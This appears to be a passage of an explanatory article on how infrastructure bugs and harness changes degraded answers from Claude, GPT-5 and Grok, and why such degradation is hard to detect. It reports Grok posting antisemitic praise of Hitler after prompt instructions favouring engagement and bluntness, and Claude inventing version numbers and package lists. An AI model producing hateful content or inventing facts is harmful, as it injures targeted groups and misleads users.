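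By August 11, 2025, Anthropic's engineers had written a reproducer and used it to trace the dropped tokens to xla_allow_excess_precision, a compiler setting that is on by default and was working as designed. On August 26, they deployed new sampling code that removed the mismatch and improved the treatment of tokens near the top-p threshold. They removed the old workaround because it no longer seemed necessary, but it had also been hiding a bug in another operation, approximate top-k.

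Finding the most probable tokens exactly means sorting a long list of scores, which in Claude's case is spread over dozens of chips or more. Approximate top-k is a shortcut that splits the scores into groups, keeps only the highest score in each group, and sorts those. It loses a token if a more probable one is in the same group.

Suppose the engine must find the top 100 tokens and divides the vocabulary at random into 1,000 groups. It misses the second most probable token only 0.1 percent of the time, but the hundredth about 9 percent of the time (1 − 0.999⁹⁹). On average it finds about 95 of the true 100, which happens to match the default target of 95 percent in the documentation of JAX, the programming library that provides the operation. The most probable token is always kept, because no other token in its group is more probable. Anthropic had accepted the approximation for that reason,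 since the mistakes should have been confined to improbable tokens, which the engine would rarely have drawn anyway.

The bug broke this guarantee. For certain model configurations and batch sizes, the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. A batch is a group of requests that the chips process together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on how many other people were using Claude at that moment.

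The bug's behavior depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so investigating it could change the result. A compiler such as XLA optimizes neighboring operations together, so adding an instruction to print an intermediate number can make it produce different machine code, which may not contain the error. The engineers eventually isolated the bug in a reproducer and sent it to the XLA team at Google. The reproducer gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which served as the reference implementation.

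Anthropic's final fix went beyond restoring the old code. Its engineers found that exact top-k, once far too slow, was now only slightly slower, so they switched to it. They also moved more of the calculations to fp32. Exact top-k can include slightly different tokens near the top-p threshold, and Anthropic advised developers that adjusting their top-p setting might help in rare cases.

### The evidence for each fault

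The compiler fault is the best explained of the three. Anthropic published the change that triggered it, described the mechanism, and had a reproducer. Of the things needed to establish a root cause, only the effect on users is uncertain, and that effect varies by model.

Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 requests. The evidence is weaker for Opus 3, where engineers rolled back the sampling code after they noticed user reports consistent with the bug. They couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 despite an extensive investigation, and rolled back the code as a precaution. On September 9, the company stated on its status page that the bug had affected some Sonnet 4 requests, but eight days later it wrote only that it believed this might have happened.

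User complaints can't show whether the compiler bug affected Sonnet 4, because the model had both of the other faults at the time. From August 26 to September 2, a user who got a bad answer from Sonnet 4 could have been on a long-context server, a TPU server with the faulty configuration, or both. If the compiler bug did affect Sonnet 4, dropping the correct token in a line of code would have produced syntax errors much like those from the faulty configuration.

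Anthropic published percentages only for the routing fault, because it could count the requests that had gone to the wrong servers, but it did not explain how this made the answers worse. For the corrupted output, it did not give a rate or name the optimization it blamed. That diagnosis rests on the distinctive symptoms, the date of the release and the recovery after the rollback.

The postmortem attributes the problems that users reported to "infrastructure bugs alone", which is more than the evidence supports. Anthropic wrote that the early complaints looked like normal variation, and some surely were, since people also complain about Claude in months without any known fault. On September 9, the company was still investigating reports about Opus 4.1, although the only fault it ever confirmed on this model had ended on August 28. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation,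 weeks too late* (I Like Kill Nerds, 2025) describes Opus 4.1 losing track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words. If this happened in September, none of the three faults clearly explains it, and it may have been a limitation of the model.

### Why Anthropic took so long

The routing fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix. All three faults got past the company's usual release checks, which were benchmarks, safety tests, speed measurements, and trials by engineers, followed by a release to a small group of users. Anthropic blamed this partly on Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. If a stray token breaks a line of code, for example, Claude may use the error message to repair the line, and the finished program will pass a test that checks only whether it works. The test scores were also noisy, which made a small decline hard to see.

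Tests that bypass the live service could not have found the routing fault, however precise they were. The model and its regular servers worked correctly, and only requests that passed through the real router could reach the wrong servers. Anthropic has therefore promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, and to use tests that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one.

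Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't read the bad answers people complained about or replay the prompts. The company asked users to report bad answers with the "thumbs down" button in its apps or the /bug command in Claude Code, and said it would build tools to investigate these reports without weakening privacy.

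The reports that did arrive seemed to contradict each other. A programmer whose requests kept going to the wrong server saw Claude get worse for hours, another user saw a word of Thai, and a customer on Vertex AI saw nothing wrong. No single cause would have explained all the complaints. Anthropic also lacked a good way to match complaints to recent changes. When negative reports jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load-balancing change, because such changes were routine.

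Some engineers thought Anthropic was drawing the wrong lesson. Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks that compare the result of one operation with a known correct answer. He noted that the published code for the compiler bug only printed its results, and that Anthropic planned to rely on more evaluations of the whole model. A unit test of approximate top-k could have checked that the highest score was always among the results, without judging the quality of the model's writing.

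An ordinary unit test might still have missed this bug, because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and next to certain operations. Roune, who led the software for an earlier generation of Google's TPUs, describes a better method for such cases. He wrote a program that complicated existing tests for an AI compiler in ways that should not change the answer, turning one test into about 20, so any change in the answer revealed a bug. Roune considers XLA the best-tested compiler of its kind but believes that approximate top-k, a fairly new operation, had not received enough testing. He ranks intermittent errors that silently produce wrong results as the worst kind of software fault, because they can pass every test before release and then go unnoticed for a long time.

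### Praise and complaints

The postmortem impressed many specialists. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, was glad that Anthropic gave so much detail, though he thought the company's reputation for reliability had suffered. OpenAI engineer Clive Chan congratulated the people who did the debugging, according to InfoQ. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether using three kinds of chip was worth the drawbacks for customers and for the speed of development. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, apologized and said it had been "a rough summer", with capacity shortages and outages even before these faults.

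Many customers were less impressed, mainly because the explanation came so late. Anthropic's notice of September 9 gave the dates of two bugs but not their causes. In *Incident Report for Anthropic* (2025), a Hacker News discussion of that notice, one person summed it up as "It's a bug, we fixed it". *I Like Kill Nerds* demanded change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. Eight days after the notice, the postmortem supplied the percentages and most of the dates, but not the logs. Kellogg appreciated the details but still called them the "minimum level of transparency".

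Anthropic had also declared the problem resolved too early. It marked its first incident, which concerned Opus, as resolved at 02:12 UTC on August 30, when it had fixed one fault but did not yet know about the others. Misrouting on Sonnet 4 peaked a day later. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit users' reactions to new models, found that talk of declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points after the release of Claude 4.1 in August 2025, and that 80 percent of it was negative. One user quoted in the study complained less about the bug than about the company, which "won't admit it's still happening". The complaint was correct if this person was using Sonnet 4 at the end of August.

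The Hacker News discussion opened with a question about whether Anthropic would credit affected customers' accounts. The postmortem mentions neither credits nor refunds. Anthropic could easily have paid everyone the same amount, but compensating people according to harm would have been hard, since it gave no rate for two of the faults and one misrouted message is very different from a week of them. The company was more generous after later complaints about Claude Code, when it reset all subscribers' usage limits, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The argument about openness also returned then, and Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented the causes.

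### The suspicion of deliberate degradation

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes widespread speculation in August that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed the models. A provider short of chips could compress the weights into fewer bits, pass some requests to a smaller model, or make the model reason for less time. Customers would pay the same price and would struggle to prove it. One participant in the Hacker News discussion was certain that Anthropic had done this, either because Claude Code had become too popular for the available capacity or because it was losing too much money. I Like Kill Nerds was suspicious because Anthropic had introduced stricter usage limits on August 28, in the middle of the decline.

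Anthropic denied the charge in the notice of September 9 and again in the postmortem, where it wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". The faults mostly support the denial. The declines began with particular releases and ended with rollbacks. Two of the faults did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. Inserting Thai words into English answers saves no computing time, and Anthropic would have had little reason to economize on Haiku, which was already cheap to run. The worst hour of misrouting was on August 31, the Sunday of a holiday weekend in the United States, when demand from businesses was probably low. If anything, usage limits also weaken the theory, because they reduce the load openly and make secret throttling less necessary.

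However, the denial covers only what Anthropic intended. The corrupted output came from a speed optimization, and approximate top-k was another such optimization. In its August 29 notice, the company acknowledged that it often makes changes to run its models more efficiently, while always aiming to preserve their quality. A commenter on Hacker News thought this contradicted Anthropic's assurances that it does not alter released models. Willison replied that the assurances concerned the weights, which Anthropic says it does not change without giving the model a new version number. Making the inference software more efficient is compatible with that promise, as long as the answers don't get worse. In August 2025 they did get worse, so users who blamed cost-cutting were partly right about the cause, even if Anthropic did not mean to lower quality.

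Another commenter guessed that speculative decoding caused the decline. In this technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. If the check is too lenient, the text drifts toward what the small model would have written. The postmortem describes different bugs, but the guess was reasonable, and it shows how blurred the line between a bug and a policy can be. The answers would be the same whether an engineer introduced an inference bug by accidentally setting the check too loosely or a manager approved that setting to save money, knowing that it makes answers slightly worse.

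The suspicion is also difficult to refute because nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic. Outsiders can't inspect the router or the configuration of the TPU servers, and finding three bugs doesn't exclude a fourth cause that the company didn't disclose. Still, there is no direct evidence of one, and people often complain that a model has got worse when nothing has changed. Willison considered Anthropic's first admission of the problem with Opus newsworthy for that reason.

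## Faults in the software around the model

In March and April 2026, users complained about Claude again, mostly about the coding assistant Claude Code. The 2025 faults had been in the servers that ran the model. This time Anthropic quickly established that its servers and API were working, and found the causes in the harness. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem Anthropic published on April 23, describes three changes, which also affected the related products Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

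| Change | In effect (2026) | Models | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Mar 4 to Apr 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Deliberate setting |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning on every turn | Mar 26 to Apr 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Bug |
| Limits on answer length | Apr 16 to Apr 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Deliberate instruction |

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude can write out intermediate reasoning, called thinking, before it answers. A setting called effort controls how much it thinks. More thinking generally improves the answer, but it takes longer and uses up the customer's allowance faster. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February with effort set to high, and some users found that it thought so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, so the company made it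 the default on March 4 and explained the change in a dialog box. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and the company reversed the decision on April 7.

The bug came from an attempt to save computation. Claude Code normally resends Claude's earlier reasoning with the rest of the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. The servers discard their stored results for a conversation (the key-value cache) after a period of inactivity, so a user who returns later has to wait while a server processes everything again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token conversation, in which a single message after an hour's break could use up a significant part of the user's allowance, InfoQ reported. From March 26, the harness was supposed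 to shorten the prompt by clearing old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block.

Suppose a programmer returns from lunch and asks Claude to fix the dates on a booking page. Claude works out that it must not change the shared calendar function, because the billing system depends on it, so it fixes the page itself. Two turns later, the conversation still contains the edit but not the reasoning behind it, and Claude may well tidy up the calendar function. Users described this kind of behavior as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

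The bug also wasted computation that the faulty code was meant to save. A server can reuse its stored results only up to the first token that differs from the previous prompt, so every deletion forced it to process part of the conversation again. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits ran out too quickly.

Anthropic limited answer length in response to a trained behavior, Opus 4.7's tendency to write a lot. According to Anthropic, this tendency makes the model smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, telling the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to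 measure the effect of each and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic did not name that evaluation or explain why the line hurt performance. A likely reason is that the model uses the text between tool calls as working notes, and has less to go on later if it isn't allowed to write down what it finds.

InfoQ reported that a Reddit user found the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had withdrawn the limits, and that the user's script to counteract those instructions improved the output. This is weak support for Anthropic's diagnosis, though InfoQ took it as confirmation, because the script countered five different failings at once and targeted the wording "short and concise", which does not appear in the line Anthropic removed.

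### A bug and two bad decisions

Only the deletion of reasoning was strictly a bug, because nobody at Anthropic had intended the software to do it. The counterfactual test works well in this case, since the forgetfulness disappears if engineers run the model with the full reasoning history and returns if they replay the prompt that the live model received.

The test gives the wrong result for the other two changes because its reference implementation uses the developer's intended settings, and Anthropic intended both medium effort and the length limits. The reference implementation would give the same hasty answers as the live service, and an engineer who applied the test mechanically would blame the weights. To recognize a deliberate choice as a harness fault, the engineer has to compare it with an alternative, such as high effort.

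Anthropic knew that medium effort made Claude slightly less capable but misjudged how many customers would mind. Some customers presumably preferred the faster replies. The company did not know that the length limits reduced Claude's performance until it ran more evaluations.

As in 2025, many users suspected that Anthropic was giving them worse service to save computing power. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic admitted to Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, but maintained that the problems had specific technical causes. One commenter quoted by InfoQ thought "latency" was a convenient excuse for cutting the cost of idle sessions. The postmortem partly supports this reading,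 since Anthropic explains in one place that it cleared old reasoning to reduce delays and in another that it did so to reduce the user's cost. Using fewer tokens would have saved Anthropic money too. The other two changes made Claude produce less text. But Anthropic told users in a dialog box when it lowered the default effort, which suggests that it was not trying to hide a cut.

### How the bug got through

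The faulty code passed reviews by several people and automated tools, unit tests, tests of the whole program, and trial use by Anthropic's staff. The fault appeared only in sessions with a break of more than an hour. Even a test that simulated such a break could have missed it, because the first deletion was intended. The test would have had to send at least one more message after that deletion to show that the harness was still deleting.

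Two unrelated experiments then hid the bug from the engineers looking for it. One concerned how Anthropic's internal servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers did not see it even when they tested the same build customers used. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. The reviewer found the bug when using Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code repositories, but not when using Opus 4.6. The bug came from an interaction between Claude Code, the API and the thinking feature, so a reviewer who saw only one of them was unlikely to find it. The experiment does not show how useful the tool would have been in March, because Anthropic already knew the code was faulty and did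 not report how often the tool raises false alarms on sound code.

The company has promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt. It will gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence. It credited users with making the diagnosis possible, especially those who sent reports with the /feedback command or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

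### The audit of 6,852 session files

The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. In early April, she wrote on Claude Code's public issue tracker that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering", according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. The complaint included an audit of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. The text, benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), opens with a note that Claude produced it from Vanik's logs. Claude's account of its own decline therefore rested on records other people could check, unlike Grok's remark about a temporary glitch.

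Claude read 6.6 files per edit between January 30 and February 12, 2.8 between February 13 and March 7, and 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6 percent to 34 percent. Claude Code had begun to hide Claude's thinking, so Vanik also estimated its length from a data field whose size correlated closely with that length in sessions where both were visible. By late February, the median estimate had fallen by two thirds.

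Most of the decline came before March 4, when the earliest of the three changes took effect, so the dates do not fit the causes Anthropic identified, although InfoQ judged that these symptoms align closely with them. Cherny, replying on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, pointed to a more likely cause, Anthropic's switch to adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how long it thinks. Anthropic made the switch on February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6. If that caused the decline, a harness setting and a trained behavior were both involved, since the harness left the length of thinking to the model and the model set it badly. Cherny also explained that hiding the thinking changed only the display. Vanik's numbers support this, because the estimated thinking had shrunk before Claude Code began to hide it.

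The audit has other weaknesses, including that it covers only one group's projects. The good period contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the two later periods. In March, Vanik also went from at most three simultaneous sessions to ten or more, on more projects. A script that blocked Claude from stopping early fired 173 times after March 8 and never before then, but this comparison means little if Vanik wrote the script only after the problem appeared, as the text suggests.

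Individual transcripts were more informative. Cherny asked users for feedback IDs, which let engineers look up the sessions, something they often could not do in 2025. After reading five transcripts from one user, Cherny confirmed that every request had used high effort, so the lower default had not caused the problem. Claude had invented details, including a software version number and a list of packages, on turns where it had not reasoned at all, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had supplied the transcripts soon posted more bad sessions.

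The postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking. Some programmers in the Hacker News discussion also noticed a decline when they used Claude through other companies' harnesses, which no change to Claude Code could have caused. These were impressions without measurements. Willison's conclusion that the harness was to blame is correct for the three documented changes, but those changes probably do not explain everything users noticed that spring.

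### Thirty-five harnesses for one model

Complaints such as Vanik's are hard to interpret because the model and the harness often change together. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) separated their effects by keeping the model fixed. They first compared how five open-source coding harnesses develop: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Alibaba's Qwen Code, OpenCode and OpenHands CLI. These had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, while two established programming tools had fewer than one. Many coding harnesses also update themselves without asking, so a programmer may use a different harness from one day to the next and blame the model for any change.

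The researchers measured quality only for Qwen Code. They installed 35 successive releases and connected each to the same copy of an open model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server, so the weights and inference software stayed the same. Each release made two attempts at the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. A task counted as solved only if the repaired program passed all its tests. The researchers also counted the tokens and tool calls each attempt used.

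The releases solved 30.5 percent of the tasks on average, with no statistically significant trend over time. The best result, 39 percent, came from one of the earliest releases, and the worst was 23 percent. Some of this variation is chance. The two attempts at a task had the same outcome 87.7 percent of the time, and with that much randomness, the scores of 35 equally good releases would typically span about 10 percentage points. The actual span was 16, so some releases were probably better than others.

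It is much harder to tell which failures come from inference bugs. Holtzman and colleagues showed with GPT-2 that a bad sampling rule can ruin a good model's output. In one case, the share of tasks solved rose from 27 to 34 percent after a release that included a five-line correction to the default sampling settings. But that release also included other changes, and over 34 steps between releases, one or two changes of seven points would be expected from chance alone.

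The increase in token use is clearer. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task on average and the latest about 668,000, or 70 percent more. The starting prompt had grown by 8 percent and the number of turns by 18 percent. These effects compound because the harness resends the conversation at every turn. If each turn adds the same amount of text, 18 percent more turns means up to 39 percent more tokens, so something else, perhaps longer tool results, must explain the rest. In one case, token use rose by 52 percent from one day's release to the next after developers rewrote the search tools and the format of tool results. The share of solved tasks stayed at 26 percent. All the project's automated checks had passed because they tested whether the code ran, not how many tokens it made the model use.

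The results may not apply to other harnesses or to stronger models. Qwen Code's developers may have tuned later releases for newer models than the one in the experiment. Each attempt also had a ten-minute limit, which puts releases that take more turns at a disadvantage. Still, the experiment shows that a harness can change a great deal and become much more expensive without solving more tasks.

### The failure of GPT-5's model switcher

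OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes it as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". On the first day, some users found GPT-5 worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o.

The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the "autoswitcher" had broken for "a chunk of the day", so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". *Sam Altman Addresses GPT-5 Rollout Issues, Brings Back GPT-4o for Users* reports that on Reddit he called the failure a "sev", engineers' shorthand for a serious incident. Presumably, hard questions that should have gone to the reasoning model went to the fast one. Altman's explanation is plausible, but he did not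 give the root cause, the exact duration or the number of requests affected.

The case is on the border between an inference bug and a harness fault. The choice of model is a setting, like effort level, but the fault sent requests to the wrong servers, as Anthropic's router did with Claude that same month. Either way, the fault was in the infrastructure, because the fast model answered as it always would have. Users saw a single product called GPT-5 and could not tell that a different model was answering. OpenAI promised to make it clearer which model was responding.

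Altman also announced changes to the "decision boundary", the rule for which questions go to which model. This problem was separate from the outage because the router is itself a trained system, which OpenAI keeps adjusting with data such as how often people switch models by hand. When a working router sends a hard question to the fast model, the mistake is trained behavior. The outage can explain why GPT-5 disappointed people on its first day, but not complaints about the router's bad choices once it was working again. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) attributed part of the disappointment to expectations that OpenAI's leaders had long been raising.

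### Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and insinuated that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white hatred. Four days later, xAI apologized and attributed the posts to an update to "a code path upstream" of the bot, which it said was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

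According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and ran for 16 hours. It mistakenly added obsolete instructions to Grok's prompt. xAI's engineers removed lines, watched the effect, and identified three that affected Grok's behavior. The first was to be blunt and not to fear offending the politically correct, the second was to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The company concluded that these lines led Grok to put engagement above its "core values" and to amplify any hatred already in a thread.

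So far this is a harness fault much like the one in Claude Code, with a change, a mechanism and a reversal. The times also fit, since sixteen hours after 11 p.m. is 3 p.m. the next day, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) noted that Grok seemed to stop posting text that afternoon. However, xAI published no results from its experiments, and Engadget pointed out that some of the offensive posts were unprovoked. An instruction to match the tone of other people's posts does not easily explain those.

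Critics disputed xAI's claim that the model played no part in Grok's antisemitic output. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models learn from unfiltered online text and that the new instructions had apparently encouraged Grok to reproduce its toxic parts. The Decoder called xAI's explanation "a flimsy excuse" and attributed the problem to Musk's efforts to give Grok his own political views, including a plan to train it on "politically incorrect facts". Musk also undercut the company's account on the day of the apology, when he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025).

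Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. The instructions explain why Grok changed on July 8, since the update altered the prompt but not the weights, but they don't explain why its posts became antisemitic. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. The hatred had to come from the posts in the thread, the weights, or both, and the weights determined how readily Grok would express it. An engineer could test how much the weights mattered by giving the same instructions and threads to several other models. If all of them praised Hitler, the instructions would be enough to explain Grok's posts. If the others were merely rude, or refused, then Grok's training had made it unusually easy to prompt into antisemitism. xAI's experiments varied only the instructions, so they can't show how much the training contributed.

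The caching bug in Claude Code caused the harness to delete the model's reasoning. Any model would lose track of its plan if that happened, however it was trained.

Two other facts suggest that the weights mattered. NPR first connected the outbreak with a different instruction, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. xAI removed that line on July 8, but The Decoder found a nearly identical one in the revised prompt, when Grok was already disowning its earlier posts. The line was evidently not enough by itself to cause the outbreak, and small differences in wording seem to have determined whether Grok praised Hitler. The outbreak was also the second such episode in two months. In May, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial and kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorized change to the system prompt.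 In their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of the US Congress asked whether the company's tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs. Correcting the prompt ended both episodes, but it could not remove a disposition in the weights that another careless instruction might trigger.

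## Why degraded answers are hard to detect

Monitoring software detects crashes automatically because they produce error codes. A server that returns bad answers on time looks healthy, so somebody has to notice that the answers are worse than they should be.

Chatbot answers are harder to check for errors than the output of ordinary software. A payroll program has a bug if it calculates a different tax today than it did yesterday from the same figures, but sampling makes a chatbot's answers vary even when nothing has changed. A request such as "write a polite reminder to my tenant" also has thousands of good answers, so engineers have no single correct one to compare the output with. And a model can recover from a wrong token and still answer well. Anthropic cited this as one reason it found its 2025 faults so late.

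Complaints are a weak signal because chatbots also fail when nothing is broken. Suppose a correctly run assistant solves 80 percent of programming tasks, and a fault cuts this to 40 percent on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8 percent of requests, the overall failure rate rises from 20 to 20.32 percent. The fault then causes about 16 of every 1,000 failed answers, so an engineer who reads failed answers at random will go through more than 60, on average, before reaching one of them, and will probably not recognize it.

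### How many test runs it takes

Instead of waiting for complaints, engineers can run a set of automatically graded tasks before and after a release and compare the success rates. Each run succeeds or fails partly by chance, so the two rates will differ even if the release changed nothing. With n runs on each side and a success rate near 80 percent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

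√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n) = √(0.32 / n)

A common rule is to take a difference seriously if it is at least two standard errors. A fall of d in the average success rate meets this rule if n is at least 4 × 0.32 / d², or 1.28 / d².

| Share of requests affected | Fall in average success rate | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.32 points | 125,000 |
| 2% | 0.8 points | 20,000 |
| 5% | 2 points | 3,200 |
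| 16% | 6.4 points | about 300 |

Halving the share of affected requests quadruples the number of runs needed to detect the fault. The first and last rows match Claude's routing fault at its start and in its worst hour. The fall from 80 to 40 percent is an assumption, because Anthropic never published how much worse the misrouted answers were. If the fall were only from 80 to 70 percent, detecting the fault at its original rate would take two million runs on each side.

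Even these numbers are optimistic. A true drop of exactly two standard errors passes the threshold only about half the time, because chance makes the measured drop smaller than the true one as often as larger. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many runs. Frequent testing also causes false alarms. A service with no fault, tested every hour, would show a drop of at least two standard errors about 200 times a year by chance, so engineers would have to raise the threshold, which again requires more runs.

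Using the same tasks on both sides reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in task difficulty no longer add noise. In the experiment with 35 releases of Qwen Code, two attempts at the same task had the same outcome 87.7 percent of the time. With that much agreement, each side would need about 48,000 runs instead of 125,000. But early releases of Qwen Code used about 391,000 tokens per attempt, so the comparison would still take nearly 38 billion tokens.

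Most of the difficulty comes from averaging a few bad answers with many good ones. If the engineers could send their tasks only to the faulty servers, they would compare success rates of 40 and 80 percent, and about ten runs on each side would be enough. Logs that record the server, chip and software version behind each answer let them split the results this way. But they don't know in advance which split will reveal the fault, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm.

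### Bugs in open inference engines

The developers of open-source inference engines discuss their bugs in public, so researchers can count how many cause a crash. Liu and colleagues started with 2,488 closed bug reports for five engines (Llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM), filed on GitHub up to December 1, 2024. They drew a random sample for each engine and removed unsuitable reports, such as feature requests, which left 929 bugs.

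Two of the researchers worked together on half of these bugs to develop categories of symptoms and causes, then labeled the other half independently. Their agreement was 0.927 for symptoms and 0.873 for causes on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third researcher settled the disagreements.

Crashes made up 65 percent of the symptoms. The rest were wrong output (13 percent), features that didn't work (11 percent), abnormal speed or resource use (6 percent), hangs (4 percent) and hidden internal errors (1 percent). Many of the crashes happened while someone was installing an engine or converting a model, before any user could ask a question. Among bugs in running services, only 55 percent caused crashes, and 18 percent caused wrong output.

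Errors in an engine's own functions, such as a badly implemented algorithm, were the most common cause, at 41 percent. Incompatible chips, software versions and libraries accounted for 29 percent, and problems with settings for 23 percent. Functional errors also caused most cases of wrong output, so an engineer who sees strange text should check the engine's algorithms first.

Because there is usually no correct answer to compare with, Liu and colleagues propose that automated tests look for five signs of bad output:

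- garbled characters
- meaningless text
- output that differs between engines or optimizations even with all randomness turned off (17 cases)
- answers that are far too short or never end (15 cases)
- excessive repetition

They tried this on Llama.cpp by automatically generating combinations of settings and watching for crashes and the five signs. Llama.cpp's developers confirmed and fixed two of the bugs found this way. One produced an answer of the wrong length, and the other caused a crash, which an ordinary test would also have caught.

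The signs mostly reveal bugs that visibly damage the text. *Ekka* (2026), a study of 70 silent errors in the open engines vLLM and SGLang, found that the most common symptom, in 43.8 percent of cases, was text that looked fine but scored lower on standard benchmarks. Such bugs are probably more common than public reports suggest, since users can report the error message from a crash but may not notice a slightly worse answer.

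Of the five signs, only inconsistent output could expose a fluent but wrong answer. Unfortunately, correctly working engines are inconsistent too.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The same prompt often produces different answers even at a temperature of zero, where there is no random draw and the answer should always be the same. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, sent 1,000 times to the open model Qwen3-235B at that setting, produced 80 different answers.

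Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company that ran the experiment, also investigated the cause. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that, in the kernels that compute a model's scores, this order generally does not depend on which of the chip's cores finishes first. This mostly rules out the explanation many engineers believed, that the order varied because cores work at the same time and finish unpredictably. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result every time.

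The order of addition depends on the size of the batch the server is processing. In a large batch, each core can compute one request's sum from beginning to end. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines their partial results.

For example, when adding 256, 1 and 1 in bf16, a single core gets 256 and two cores can get 258, although both kernels work as designed. Such differences are usually harmless. But if two tokens have nearly the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the engine picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. The server would give identical answers if it received the same set of requests again, but an individual user can't control the other requests.

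The company's remedy is kernels that add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. These can be slower because some cores may be idle when the batch is small. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem and describes work to remove it from SGLang. With such kernels and one fixed type of chip, engineers could check an answer by rerunning the request and looking for any difference. This is harder for a provider that uses several types of chip.

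Without such kernels, an answer can change, or depend on how busy the server is, even when there is no fault. But Claude's compiler bug also appeared only with certain batch sizes, so engineers can't assume that every such variation is harmless rounding.

### Testing a service from outside

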